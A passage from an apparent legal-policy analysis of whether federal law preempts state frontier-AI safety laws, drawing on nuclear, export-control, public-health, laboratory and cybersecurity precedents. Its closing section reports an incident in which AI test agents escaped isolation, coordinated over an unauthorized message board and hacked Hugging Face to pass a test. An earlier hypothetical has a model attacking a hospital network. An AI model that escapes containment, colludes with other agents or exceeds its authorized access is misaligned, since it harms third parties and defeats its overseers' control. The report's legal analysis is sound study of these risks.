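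### How frontier AI compares

Operating a nuclear power reactor in the United States requires a federal licence. But no federal agency licenses frontier models, and CAISI tests them only by agreement with the developers.

Congress has not passed a statute like the Atomic Energy Act for frontier AI, so a court asked to find that federal law occupies the field would have no federal standards for safety frameworks to compare with California's. This lack of federal standards makes frontier AI in 2026 more like uranium mining than nuclear power plants.

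Plutonium is also easier to track than model weights, because inspectors can weigh it. At Kerr-McGee's plant, they compared the amount that had arrived with the amount still there and found slightly more missing than federal rules allowed. Model weights are computer files, so a thief can copy them without removing anything, and no licence condition can bring back every copy. This makes exclusive federal control harder to achieve, but it doesn't make the states better regulators, since they can't recover a leaked model either.

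Section 274 also divides authority between the NRC and the states using a physical test, which is whether a quantity of plutonium is enough to form a critical mass. The states' threshold of 10²⁶ operations is only a rough guide to how dangerous an AI model is. Newsom objected that smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous as larger ones, or more so. If federal authority depended on computing power, the states could therefore be left to regulate the more dangerous model.

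AI developers have some of the same fears about ruinous lawsuits that nuclear companies had in 1957, but they have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act, which limits liability and provides government-backed compensation. Congress addressed the nuclear companies' fears by sharing the cost of an accident, and it let injured people keep their claims under state law. The White House's proposal to stop states from penalizing developers for other people's unlawful use of their models would protect developers without creating a compensation fund.

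### Nuclear law as a model for Congress

Supporters of exclusive federal authority can accept all these differences and still argue that Congress should follow the nuclear model. Congress recognized that nuclear technology had military uses and could cause disaster, put experts in charge of its most dangerous parts, and left local matters to the states. It could do the same for AI by having a federal commission license frontier models while states regulate the use of AI in schools and hospitals.

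There is a good practical case for federal exclusivity. In 1959 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) told Congress that no state was likely to be able to handle the technical questions about the more hazardous materials in the foreseeable future. The Eighth Circuit quoted a legal scholar's warning that if the AEC was short of staff, state licensing agencies would be worse off. The scholar also feared that separate state proceedings would expose trade secrets and make it harder for companies to standardize safer designs. An AI developer could make the same complaints about having several state licensing systems, but they would be weaker against a duty to publish a framework.

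The federal government took responsibility for nuclear safety as well as authority over it. The Atomic Energy Commission had to license plants and enforce its standards. The White House's framework for AI would remove the states' authority over AI development without creating a new regulator. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to nuclear regulation, since it would let a federal official suspend a dangerous model. But developers still wouldn't need a licence before releasing one.

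Exclusive control also makes a federal mistake harder to correct. Once the AEC had set its discharge limits, Minnesota could not set stricter ones to protect its residents. The AEC was promoting nuclear power as well as regulating it. If Congress had one agency both promote and regulate AI, that agency might set weak standards to help American companies, and no state could set stricter ones.

### A nuclear-style law for frontier AI

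Suppose Congress creates a commission to license the training and release of all models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, set safety standards and inspect developers. The statute lets states sign agreements to regulate smaller models. Like the Atomic Energy Act, it does not expressly preempt state law on frontier safety. Oregon then passes a law that requires frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year and pay damages to people their models injure.

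Oregon would almost certainly lose the framework requirement. The requirement's purpose is safety, and forcing developers to keep their promises would directly affect how they test and release models. Oregon could argue that it sets no safety level of its own, because developers write their own frameworks, but that would not change the requirement's purpose or effect. It also would not help that a developer could obey both governments, since the same was true in Minnesota. Oregon could still require developers to disclose their prices or service failures to business customers if the rule regulated ordinary commerce and had no substantial effect on safety decisions.

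The audit would fail for the same reason. Oregon's auditor would check precautions that the federal commission had already reviewed when it granted the licence. If Oregon signed an agreement, it would replace the commission as the regulator of smaller models, including specialized biology models. It could then require audits of those models, but its rules would have to be compatible with federal ones.

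The right to damages would mostly survive. Suppose a licensed model breaks into a Portland hospital's network without instructions and disables its equipment, and a patient dies. Under *Silkwood*, the family could sue for negligence and ask for punitive damages, even if the developer had followed most of the commission's rules. Oregon would have a weaker case if its law made a developer liable just for skipping a safety test that the state had designed, because a court could treat that law as a safety regulation enforced through lawsuits.

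Less of state liability law would survive if Congress copied nuclear law as it has stood since the 1988 amendments to the Price-Anderson Act. Federal courts can now hear claims over a nuclear accident, but they still take most liability rules from state law. Courts can't award punitive damages against a company if the government has to cover its liability for the accident. Several appeals courts have also held that an operator that stayed within federal radiation limits was not negligent. Under similar rules, the patient's family might have to prove that the developer had broken a federal safety standard, and could recover only compensatory damages.

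If the developer harassed an engineer for reporting the danger, the engineer could probably sue under Oregon's ordinary employment and injury law, as Vera English did in North Carolina. A state law specifically for AI whistleblowers, like the one in SB 53, would be harder to defend because its purpose would be to improve AI safety.

Oregon could also refuse permission for a new data center because it would raise electricity bills, much as California refused new nuclear plants. Refusing would protect Oregonians from the cost of the data center but not from the AI model to be trained there, because the developer could train it in Nevada and offer it to Oregonians over the internet.

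## Export controls on chips and model weights

Congress has let the Commerce Department control exports of the chips that train frontier models, though it has not passed a nuclear-style law for frontier AI. A company needs a federal licence to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to a customer in China, and no state issues licences of its own. A developer challenging SB 53 could therefore argue that the federal government already governs AI as a national-security matter. The strength of that argument depends on what the export rules regulate.

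### How the controls work

Three departments administer U.S. export controls, as Cremean (2025) explains in *AI Export Controls*. The State Department licenses weapons exports, the Treasury administers sanctions, and the Commerce Department handles "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Commerce gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations.

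BIS keeps a list of controlled items, and whether an exporter needs a licence for one depends on the item and the destination country. It also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies and organizations it considers a threat. Suppliers often need a licence to send them products that they could otherwise export without one. Other rules restrict particular uses, such as missile programs. Most everyday exports need no licence, and BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (2026) distinguishes between being subject to the regulations and needing a licence.

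Under the export control statute, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019), a company can be fined up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, for each violation. Anyone who willfully breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years.

An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. The Act's definition includes releasing technology or source code to a "foreign person" inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. If a company in San Jose shows a controlled design to a Chinese engineer on a work visa, it has exported the design to China. Citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum are not foreign persons, wherever they were born.

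The regulations don't cover published information and software, or the results of fundamental research. A developer that posts its model's weights online for anyone to download therefore generally doesn't need a licence, even though people in China can download them.

### What the controls cover in AI

The Commerce Department has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022 but has done much less to control software. Cremean describes the existing software controls as narrow and aimed at niche products, and she argues that many broader controls would be ineffective.

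The main attempt at something broader was the AI diffusion rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It sorted countries into tiers, required licences for advanced chips worldwide, and controlled the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold the state laws also use. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally remove most of the rule, including the entry for model weights, until November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

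Export restrictions on particular recipients and uses still apply to unpublished weights, so a developer would probably need a licence to send them to a company on the Entity List. But no export rule now applies specifically to the weights of the most capable models.

Policy on selling chips to China has also changed repeatedly. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 225,000 for Tencent and Alibaba, which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. Suppliers had delivered none of these chips by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China.

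Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries, particularly in Southeast Asia. The November 2026 rule tries to stop this. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a U.S. arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) estimates that 758 H100 or H200 chips would exceed the limit. The supplier has to find out who the data center's customers are. If the data center won't provide the information and the supplier goes ahead anyway, BIS will presume that the supplier knows about a forbidden use.

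The rule also applies to chips after they are sold. A data center in Malaysia that starts renting enough computing power to a Chinese company needs a licence, even if it bought the chips for someone else, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences, although American-owned recipients are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The rule is in force, but BIS will take comments until January 19, 2027, and may revise it.

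Congress may go further. Lau and colleagues report that on December 1 lawmakers were trying to attach several chip bills to the annual defense bill, and that the leaders of both parties in the House supported chip restrictions. One of the bills, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently stop Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. ML Strategies' *2026 AI Policy and Semiconductor Outlook* says the version that a House committee approved in January would restrict Nvidia's Blackwell chips for two years. These proposals deal with China's access to computing power and would not set safety rules for models used in the United States.

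### Control over exports and safety at home

Export controls need one national policy because a state's own ban could weaken the President's bargaining position with China, as Massachusetts's sanctions on Burma weakened the President's position with that country in *Crosby*. Officials also need intelligence about foreign buyers, and the Export Control Reform Act requires Commerce to consider threat information from the Director of National Intelligence when it reviews licences for certain emerging technologies.

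SB 53 addresses dangers that can arise without an export. Suppose an American citizen in Fresno uses a model on a server in Oregon to get help making a pathogen. Nothing has gone abroad or to a foreign person, so there has been no export. Export law would not have required the developer to test for this danger beforehand or to report the incident afterward. Even the November rule on rented computing doesn't cover data centers inside the United States.

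A developer could cite one part of the Act that comes closer to safety regulation. It directs the President to require Americans, wherever they are, to get a licence for activities that may support the development of chemical or biological weapons. This gives the federal government a role in preventing one of the disasters in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. But a developer can comply with both this requirement and a state duty to publish a safety framework, and Congress did not use the Act to set standards for such frameworks.

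Export law excludes published technology, so it mostly doesn't apply to a developer's decision to publish a model's weights. That may be the riskiest decision a developer makes, because it can't be undone. SB 53 applies to a frontier developer whether or not it publishes its weights. If export control occupied the whole field of AI security, states could not require even a risk assessment before a developer published its weights.

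The diffusion rule also shows what can happen when only one government has authority. For eighteen months, the rule on model weights remained in place but BIS declined to enforce it, and no state could enforce it instead. That may be acceptable for a single trade policy, but it is much less so for protecting people from a model that someone is using in their own city.

### A preemption clause about boycotts

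The 2018 Act expressly preempts state laws about taking part in, or giving information about, foreign boycotts of countries friendly to the United States. That preemption clause is in a separate part of the Act, and the part on export controls has no such clause. A developer therefore can't claim that the Act expressly preempts SB 53.

California could go further and argue that Congress knew how to displace state law and chose to do so only for boycotts. The Supreme Court accepted a limited version of this reasoning in *Freightliner v. Myrick* (1995). Accident victims sued truck makers under state law for leaving out antilock brakes, and the makers argued that federal safety law preempted the suits. The Court said that an express preemption clause may support an inference that Congress meant to displace no other state law, but that courts must still check for a conflict between state and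 federal law. It found none because no federal standard on stopping distances was then in force for those trucks.

The inference is weak for state laws about exports. Congress first passed the boycott clause in 1977, after New York and several other states had enacted their own laws against the Arab League's boycott of Israel, so it had a reason to mention those laws. State export licences hardly existed, so Congress had much less reason to mention them. If Illinois began licensing chip sales to Malaysia, a court could still find a conflict with the federal system.

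Illinois might cite another section, under which the Act does not supersede "any other laws authorizing control over the export or reexport of any item". But the rest of that section is about coordinating federal agencies, so Congress probably meant other federal laws.

The inference is more useful to California. SB 53 does not regulate exports, and the developer faces the same difficulty as the truck makers in *Freightliner*, because there is no federal standard for safety frameworks that the state standard could conflict with. The developer needs to identify a specific duty under state law that would make it break an export rule. Audits are the most likely source of such a duty.

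### When a state auditor is a foreign national

Suppose that in 2028 a developer in San Francisco hires a Chicago firm for the audit that Illinois requires. The firm's biology specialist is a Chinese citizen on a work visa. She wants to check whether the developer tested its model's ability to help with biological weapons as thoroughly as it promised in its framework.

Whether the developer needs a licence depends on what it shows her:

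| Material | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The published safety framework | No | Published information is outside the regulations |
| Records showing when tests took place and who approved the release | Almost certainly not | They don't explain how to develop, produce or use a controlled item |
| Unpublished instructions for producing a listed pathogen, which the developer's biologists wrote to grade the model's answers | Yes | The control list covers production technology for some dangerous pathogens |
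| Unpublished model weights | Probably not | Weights no longer have their own entry on the control list |

If the specialist became a permanent resident, the developer could show her all of this material without an export licence. Sending the pathogen instructions to a colleague in the developer's Shanghai office would be an ordinary export, even if the colleague were an American citizen. If Commerce controlled weights again without exempting releases inside the country, showing them to a specialist without permanent residence could require a licence.

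The precautions that Illinois allows, such as a ban on note-taking, would not solve the problem with the pathogen instructions, because a foreign national can receive technology just by looking at it. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (2012), an older version of the regulations, listed visual inspection among the ways of releasing technology.

The developer also couldn't defend itself by saying that Illinois had ordered the audit. The Act requires controls to apply whatever the circumstances of a transfer, even if a contract calls for it. The developer would have to apply for a licence before showing her the instructions. Congress has said that Commerce should generally decide applications within about 30 days, but this isn't guaranteed, so a developer with an audit deadline should apply early.

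None of this makes the audit itself illegal, because Illinois requires an independent audit but doesn't require this specialist to read this document. The firm could give the pathogen instructions to a colleague who is a citizen or permanent resident and let the specialist examine everything else. It should not reserve the work for citizens, since export law treats permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum the same way as citizens, and federal employment law protects them from that kind of discrimination. The developer could obey both governments, so federal law would not have to override the Illinois law.

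The result might be different if she were the only available auditor with the necessary expertise and Illinois required an expert to read the instructions by March 1. The developer could rely on *PLIVA v. Mensing*, the generic-drug case, in which the Supreme Court held that a company cannot comply with both state and federal law if it needs a federal agency's special permission to satisfy the state. The developer might therefore win even before Commerce decided on the licence. Illinois could reply that the cases differ because Congress set up an ordinary licensing process for exactly this kind of release, but a court might well side with the developer.

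Even then, the developer would be excused only from showing her the instructions. It would still have to give her the test records, finish the rest of the audit and publish a summary. A court would have no reason to strike down the audit requirement for developers whose auditors are all permanent residents, and the Illinois act's severability clause would help protect the other duties. Illinois could avoid the dispute by extending the deadline while an application is pending, or by accepting an audit report that identifies what the auditor could not examine.

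State officials would need to be careful too, because the Act's definition of a person includes governments and their agencies. If the auditor's full report contained controlled technology, the state office that received it might need a licence before showing it to an employee on a work visa. A short incident report is unlikely to cause this problem, since it doesn't have to explain how to make anything.

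Moving audits to the federal level would not remove the conflict. The FRONTIER Act would also rely on private auditors. Some of them will be foreign nationals, who would need licences to see the same instructions. But the Commerce Department would run both the audit program and export licensing, so it could decide before an audit begins which auditors may see controlled material. Illinois would have to ask Commerce to do the same for its auditors.

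## State authority over disease, laboratories, cybersecurity and military matters

Exports need a federal licence partly because they put American technology in foreign hands. Kevin Frazier's claim about exclusive federal authority is much broader because it covers threats such as biological weapons wherever they arise. But states already have a substantial role in managing biological, cyber and military risks, so these risks are not federal by nature. County health officers can order people with tuberculosis to isolate, New York examines banks' defenses against hackers, and every governor commands soldiers.

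### Quarantine and vaccination

In 1898, a year after an epidemic, Louisiana passed a law that let its board of health keep people out of infected areas even if they were healthy. The board reasoned that newcomers would give the disease more people to infect. That autumn it refused to let a French steamship, the *Britannia*, land Italian immigrants at New Orleans. The ship's owner sued, arguing that the board was interfering with foreign commerce and violating treaties and federal immigration and quarantine laws.

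The shipowner lost 7–2 in *Compagnie Francaise de Navigation a Vapeur v. Louisiana State Board of Health*. White (1902) explained that state quarantine laws are valid until Congress displaces them, even if they stop a foreign ship. The treaty the shipowner mainly relied on covered certificates that the port a ship had left was free of disease. It did not stop anyone from responding to disease at the port where the ship arrived.

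Congress had passed a quarantine act in 1893, but the act required federal health officials to help state and local boards enforce their own rules. If those rules were too weak, the Treasury Secretary could add to them, and the President could enforce the additions if the state would not. White concluded that Congress had not meant to abolish the state systems.

The two dissenters, Henry Brown and John Marshall Harlan, accepted that a state could hold a ship while doctors looked for disease, but they objected that keeping out healthy people went further than Louisiana needed to protect itself and broke the treaties. A developer could object in the same way to a state AI law that did too much damage to trade. That objection would challenge how the state had used its power without disputing that it had the power.

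Three years later Harlan wrote the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). Smallpox was spreading in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the city's board of health had ordered residents to be vaccinated. Henning Jacobson refused and was fined five dollars. He argued that the order violated his liberty. The case is indirect evidence about federal and state power because he did not argue that only the federal government could issue such an order.

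In a brief discussion of federal power, Harlan wrote that the states kept the police power when they joined the Union, but that a local health rule must yield if it conflicts with "the exercise by the General Government of any power" the Constitution gives it. The word "exercise" is a problem for a developer who claims that federal authority is exclusive, because it suggests that a federal power displaces state law only when the government uses it.

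The decision also bears on whether states know enough to regulate dangerous technology. Jacobson had offered to prove that vaccination was harmful and ineffective. The Court replied that the legislature may choose between conflicting medical theories, so Massachusetts did not have to show that it understood smallpox better than anyone else.

States still do most disease control, as Open Casebook's *Compagnie Francaise de Navigation a Vapeur v. State Board of Health* notes. The Public Health Service Act lets the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) act against diseases that enter the country or spread between states, but it leaves state health laws in force unless they conflict with federal action under the act. In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021), the Supreme Court stopped the CDC from using the act to ban evictions during the coronavirus pandemic, because Congress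 had authorized measures more like inspection and fumigation.

### Laboratories

Federal law has a larger role in laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Under the select-agent rules, a laboratory must register with the federal government before possessing, using or transferring any of a list of pathogens and toxins, such as the Ebola virus, and the FBI checks the people who will have access to them. The rules don't apply to anything that isn't on the list. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) calls them a partial exception to the lack of an overarching, enforceable federal law on laboratory safety. Federal policy generally doesn't cover privately funded research outside these rules.

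The federal government tightened its policy in July 2026, mostly by setting conditions on federal funding. It will no longer fund "dangerous gain-of-function research", which includes experiments that make a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment and that could seriously harm society (United States Government, 2026). Institutions that fail to recognize and report such research can lose their current federal funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years.

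The University of Florida's *United States Government (USG) Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) tells its researchers that the federal policy applies to all their work, whoever funds it. The policy requires universities with federal grants to look for dangerous experiments in their privately funded research and report them every year, but it only "strongly" encourages them to stop those experiments. It is even less strict for companies that take no federal money. According to a footnote, "additional statutory action is required" to stop this research nationwide.

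Florida had already gone further. Florida Statutes' *Enhanced potential pandemic pathogen research prohibited* (2023) bans research in the state that is reasonably likely to create a pathogen with pandemic potential by making an existing one more contagious or more harmful. The state health department can ask a court to stop such research. Governor Ron DeSantis said Florida was the first state to formally ban gain-of-function research, and Field (2023) reported that he had acted while federal officials were still reviewing their own funding rules. The Florida Senate still lists the ban among the 2026 statutes.

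If a privately funded company in Tampa wanted to make a virus more contagious, and the virus wasn't on the select-agent list, Florida law would stop the company but the July 2026 policy would not. A bill filed in the Texas Legislature in 2025, *An Act relating to restricting research on potentially pandemic pathogens*, proposed civil penalties for similar research and described such research as a biosecurity weakness of the state.

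Local governments have regulated laboratories too. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory in Cambridge for recombinant-DNA research, in which scientists combine genetic material from different organisms. The federal safety guidelines bound only researchers with federal funding. The city council paused the work and asked a panel of residents to study it. In 1977 the council passed an ordinance that made the guidelines compulsory for all researchers in Cambridge and added some precautions. The ordinance evidently didn't drive the industry away, since Cambridge later became one of the world's main centers of biotechnology, though this doesn't show that the ordinance helped.

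None of these rules deals directly with an AI model that helps someone design a pathogen. The July 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign institution, person or country of concern. The policy applies once a researcher proposes to make the agent. A White House office will convene a group to monitor developments in AI and biology, but this doesn't impose a safety duty on developers.

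### Synthetic DNA

A person with a design for a virus still needs genetic material to build it. Laboratories can order DNA from commercial suppliers or make it on a benchtop machine. Until recently, federal officials asked suppliers to check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences but did not require it.

According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The United States issues new rules on synthetic DNA") (王, 2026), the federal government told the researchers it funds on November 5, 2026, to buy synthetic DNA only from approved suppliers that make these checks. The requirement will take effect in stages over 340 days. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed it but pointed out that it does not cover other customers. He also warned that suppliers have to screen only sequences of at least 50 base pairs, so a terrorist could order shorter pieces from several companies and join them.

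王 reports that the federal government put the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which also houses CAISI, in charge of running the system but did not give it enough money to do so. Drew Endy of Stanford said the agency had a great deal to do in a short time. This is another reason not to assume that the federal government will have the staff it needs whenever a risk is national.

Five weeks earlier, on September 30, California's gene-synthesis bill, AB 1864, had become law (CalMatters, 2026). The version that legislators considered in June would have stopped companies from making or selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the state unless they followed a 2024 federal screening framework (California Legislature, *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers*, 2026). Violations could cost up to $1,000. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment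 manufacturers and providers* (2026) described a similar restriction on machines sold or delivered to customers in California.

It was unclear whether the federal framework was still in force. According to another analysis from the California Legislature, President Trump had ordered officials in 2025 to revise or replace it, and Pennsylvania State University had reported on its website that it was on hold. California was therefore preparing to make companies follow guidance that the federal government might have stopped using. A state can do that under its own police power, whether or not the federal guidance is current.

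New York legislators proposed rules for DNA suppliers and equipment makers in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the public health law* (2026). In Congress, Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced a bill that would tell the Commerce Department to require screening by suppliers nationwide, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative also urges Congress to close the gap. A national law makes sense because a terrorist turned away by a supplier in California could order from one in a state with no rule. But the need for a national law does not make California's law invalid in the meantime.

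### Cybersecurity

New York has regulated cybersecurity in its financial industry since 2017. Its rules (23 NYCRR 500) cover banks, insurers and other companies licensed by the state's Department of Financial Services. These companies must assess their risks, control access to their systems and normally report a serious incident within 72 hours. Since late 2023 they have also had to report a ransom payment within 24 hours. The RAISE Act uses the same 72-hour deadline for frontier AI incidents (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*), and the same department will receive the reports.

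The department enforces these rules against companies based elsewhere. In 2019 an intruder got into an employee's email account at Residential Mortgage Services, a lender in Maine. The account contained borrowers' private information, but the company did not identify whose data was exposed or report the breach to New York. State examiners discovered the breach the following year, and in 2021 the company agreed to pay $1.5 million.

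Congress has left room for state rules on financial privacy and data breaches. The federal law on financial privacy preserves state laws that give customers greater protection. Congress has never passed a general law requiring companies to tell people when hackers steal their data. California's requirement took effect in 2003, and by 2018 all fifty states had one.

State regulation also covers companies' responses to cyberattacks attributed to foreign governments. In December 2020, companies learned that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds software, which thousands of organizations used to manage their networks. The federal government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, imposed sanctions and expelled diplomats. New York's financial regulator told the companies it supervises to report whether the attack had affected them, and later reviewed how they had responded.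 It could do this without deciding who was behind the attack or what the United States should do about Russia.

SB 53 is closer to New York's part of that work, because it requires companies to look for weaknesses and report failures. New York's regulator can enforce its rules more easily than California's emergency office can, because it licenses the companies it regulates and sends examiners to inspect them. This also makes New York's rules a heavier use of state power than SB 53.

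### Chemical plants

Most people would expect the federal government to handle terrorism alone. In 2006 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to regulate security at chemical plants that terrorists might attack or steal from. Plants that the department considered high-risk, of which there were about 3,200 by 2023, had to assess their weaknesses and get its approval for a security plan.

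New Jersey had imposed compulsory security measures in 2005. It also had a Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act, passed after a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Under that act, the state later required plants to consider whether they could switch to safer chemicals or processes. The first federal rules raised the possibility that they would override stricter state ones, so in 2007 Congress allowed states to set stricter security standards unless there was an actual conflict with the federal law.

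The federal program lapsed on July 28, 2023. The House had voted 409–1 to renew it, but one senator's objection blocked quick passage in the Senate. Two years later, Congress had still not restored it. Federal inspectors could no longer require plants to follow their security plans, and the department could no longer check workers' names against its terrorist watchlist. New Jersey's rules remained in force because they did not depend on the federal program.

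Most states had no comparable rules, so for much of the country the lapse removed the main rules on protecting these plants from terrorists. That is a good argument for a permanent federal program. But if Congress had barred states from regulating the plants' security in 2006, the lapse would have left New Jersey unprotected too, even though nearly every member of the House wanted to keep the federal program.

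### The armed forces

Frazier's argument is strongest on the military. The Constitution gives the war powers to Congress and the President and leaves the states only the power to appoint the militia's officers and train it according to rules that Congress sets.

Le Roy Torres, a Texas state trooper and Army reservist, was exposed to smoke from burning waste in Iraq and came home with damaged lungs. He could no longer work as a trooper, so he asked for a different job with the state police, and Texas refused. A federal law lets returning service members sue an employer in these circumstances, but Texas argued that Congress could not let a private person sue a state without the state's consent.

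Texas lost 5–4 in *Torres v. Texas Department of Public Safety* (2022). Justice Stephen Breyer wrote for the majority that the Constitution "strongly suggests a complete delegation of authority" over the common defense. He reasoned that the states had agreed, on joining the Union, that their sovereignty would yield to federal policy on the armed forces. He quoted Hamilton's test from *Federalist No. 32* and thought a state's attempt to frustrate this policy would be the sort of contradiction Hamilton had in mind.

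A developer could quote that passage against SB 53, but in *Torres*, Texas was resisting a federal statute passed under Congress's power to build and maintain the armed forces. A duty to publish a safety framework doesn't affect who serves in the Army or how it fights. The decision would help developers much more if a state tried to stop them from supplying models to the armed forces, especially if Congress had told the Pentagon to buy those models.

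Even without a statute like the one in *Torres*, states can't interfere with military operations. In *Tarble's Case* (1872), the Supreme Court held that a Wisconsin court official could not order the Army to release a soldier who had enlisted while underage. In 1898, Louisiana's health board applied its quarantine to "immigrants, soldiers or others". The *Britannia* case didn't involve soldiers, but Louisiana would probably have lost if it had kept a federal regiment from reaching its post.

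State law can still apply to some federal activity. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the Court held that a state could not require a federal mail driver to get a state driving licence, but Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes suggested that the driver might still have to follow a general rule about how to turn at street corners. Similarly, California could not decide which AI model the Army may use to plan an airstrike, but the model's developer may still have to follow state laws that apply to its other business.

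A governor also commands the state's National Guard unless the President calls it into federal service. In 2019 the governor of Louisiana sent Guard cyber specialists to help school districts after hackers disabled their computers. The federal government can override a governor's authority when it needs the troops. In *Perpich v. Department of Defense* (1990), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Congress could send Minnesota Guard members to train in Central America over the governor's objection.

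### One rule for a product used everywhere

The states and the federal government share responsibility for preventing and responding to domestic disasters, while the federal government controls war, foreign intelligence and diplomacy. A single attack can involve all of these. If someone released an engineered virus in Sacramento, county officials could isolate patients, the CDC could restrict travel to Nevada, and the FBI could look for the attacker. California could not retaliate if a foreign government was responsible.

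SB 53 is a preventive law, but a developer could argue that frontier models don't fit the pattern because one state's rule changes a product that people use everywhere. Florida's laboratory ban applies only within the state, and a scientist who dislikes it can move to Georgia. If Florida prohibited offering a model that could design the same pathogens, developers might remove that ability for everyone, including vaccine researchers in Georgia.

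The public-health cases give this reply some support. In *Jacobson*, the U.S. Supreme Court said the states' health power covers matters within their territory that do not necessarily "affect the people of other States". In the *Britannia* case, White repeated an earlier explanation that states may regulate some kinds of commerce because "different rules might be suitable in different localities". New Orleans faced epidemics that Minnesota did not, but a model's ability to help make a weapon does not vary from state to state.

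Vaccine regulation supports the developer's case better than quarantine does. In 1901 a contaminated medicine killed 13 children in St. Louis. The following year, Congress required makers of vaccines and similar products sold across state lines to get a federal licence. Massachusetts could still decide who had to be vaccinated, but the federal government regulated how companies made the vaccine. The White House wants a similar division between developing AI and using it. But Congress created the vaccine licence by statute, and it has not passed such a statute for frontier models.

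The states' existing powers also reach further than the reply suggests. The Maine lender could hardly run a secure email system for borrowers in New York and an insecure one for everyone else. A company that makes benchtop DNA machines might build California's screening into every machine it sells. These rules can affect people in other states, and a developer would have to show why the same kind of effect makes a frontier AI law unconstitutional.

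The reply is weakest against laws that require disclosure. In the fall of 2004 ChoicePoint, a data broker in Georgia, found it had sold personal records to criminals posing as legitimate businesses. In February 2005 it notified about 35,000 people in California, the only state that required notice. After a public outcry, it notified about 110,000 people elsewhere. California's law helped people in other states learn that they were at risk, even though it hadn't changed what ChoicePoint sold there.

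## Whether loss of control is a national-security matter or a product-safety harm

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside its developer's or operator's authority and they can't promptly stop it. It is harder to classify than the diseases and human attackers that quarantine laws and bank-security rules guard against, because it can do harm that nobody wanted. A threat to national security sounds like a job for the federal government, but loss of control could also be seen as an accident caused by a careless company, and state courts have long experience with such accidents.

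### What the label changes

Whether loss of control is classed as a national-security matter or a product-safety harm affects who investigates, how much the public learns and whether victims get any money. Security officials can act quickly and in secret, but they don't usually compensate anyone. Courts work slowly and mostly in public, and they can make a careless company pay the people it injured.

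In 1948 a B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed in Georgia. The widows of three civilians on board sued the government and asked for the accident report. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it to protect military secrets. The report became public decades later and was mostly about an engine fire and modifications that the Air Force had failed to make.

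A security purpose can also defeat a claim under state law. A Marine helicopter pilot survived a crash off Virginia but drowned, and his father sued, blaming an escape hatch that opened outward against the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that state law can't hold a military supplier liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the supplier had disclosed the dangers it knew about. No statute contained that rule. The developer of a model that the Pentagon had specified in detail could try to use this defense, but it would not be available to a company testing its own model for its own purposes.

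### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. To measure their full ability, it turned off some of the safeguards it uses in public products and relied on keeping the models off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents, which are copies of a model working through tasks on their own, got around that isolation and exchanged messages without authorization. They looked online for ways to pass the test, and some broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

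*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt 2026) summarizes an outside inquiry by two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents used the unauthorized message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had limited the inquiry to the agents' conduct from July 7 to 13 and excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards. The inquiry therefore can't settle whether OpenAI was careful enough, which would be the main issue in a negligence suit.

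The main victim was Hugging Face. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no tampering with its public models. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines and hire forensic specialists. OpenAI's updates (2026) add that the agents used four accounts on four other services. The damage was to data and computer systems, and the largest cost was probably investigating and repairing them.

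### The national-security case

The attack was too fast for ordinary legal processes such as a court hearing. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 actions by the intruder, which moved through several of the company's internal systems over a weekend. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon, so a federal agency might have to deal with several such attacks at once.

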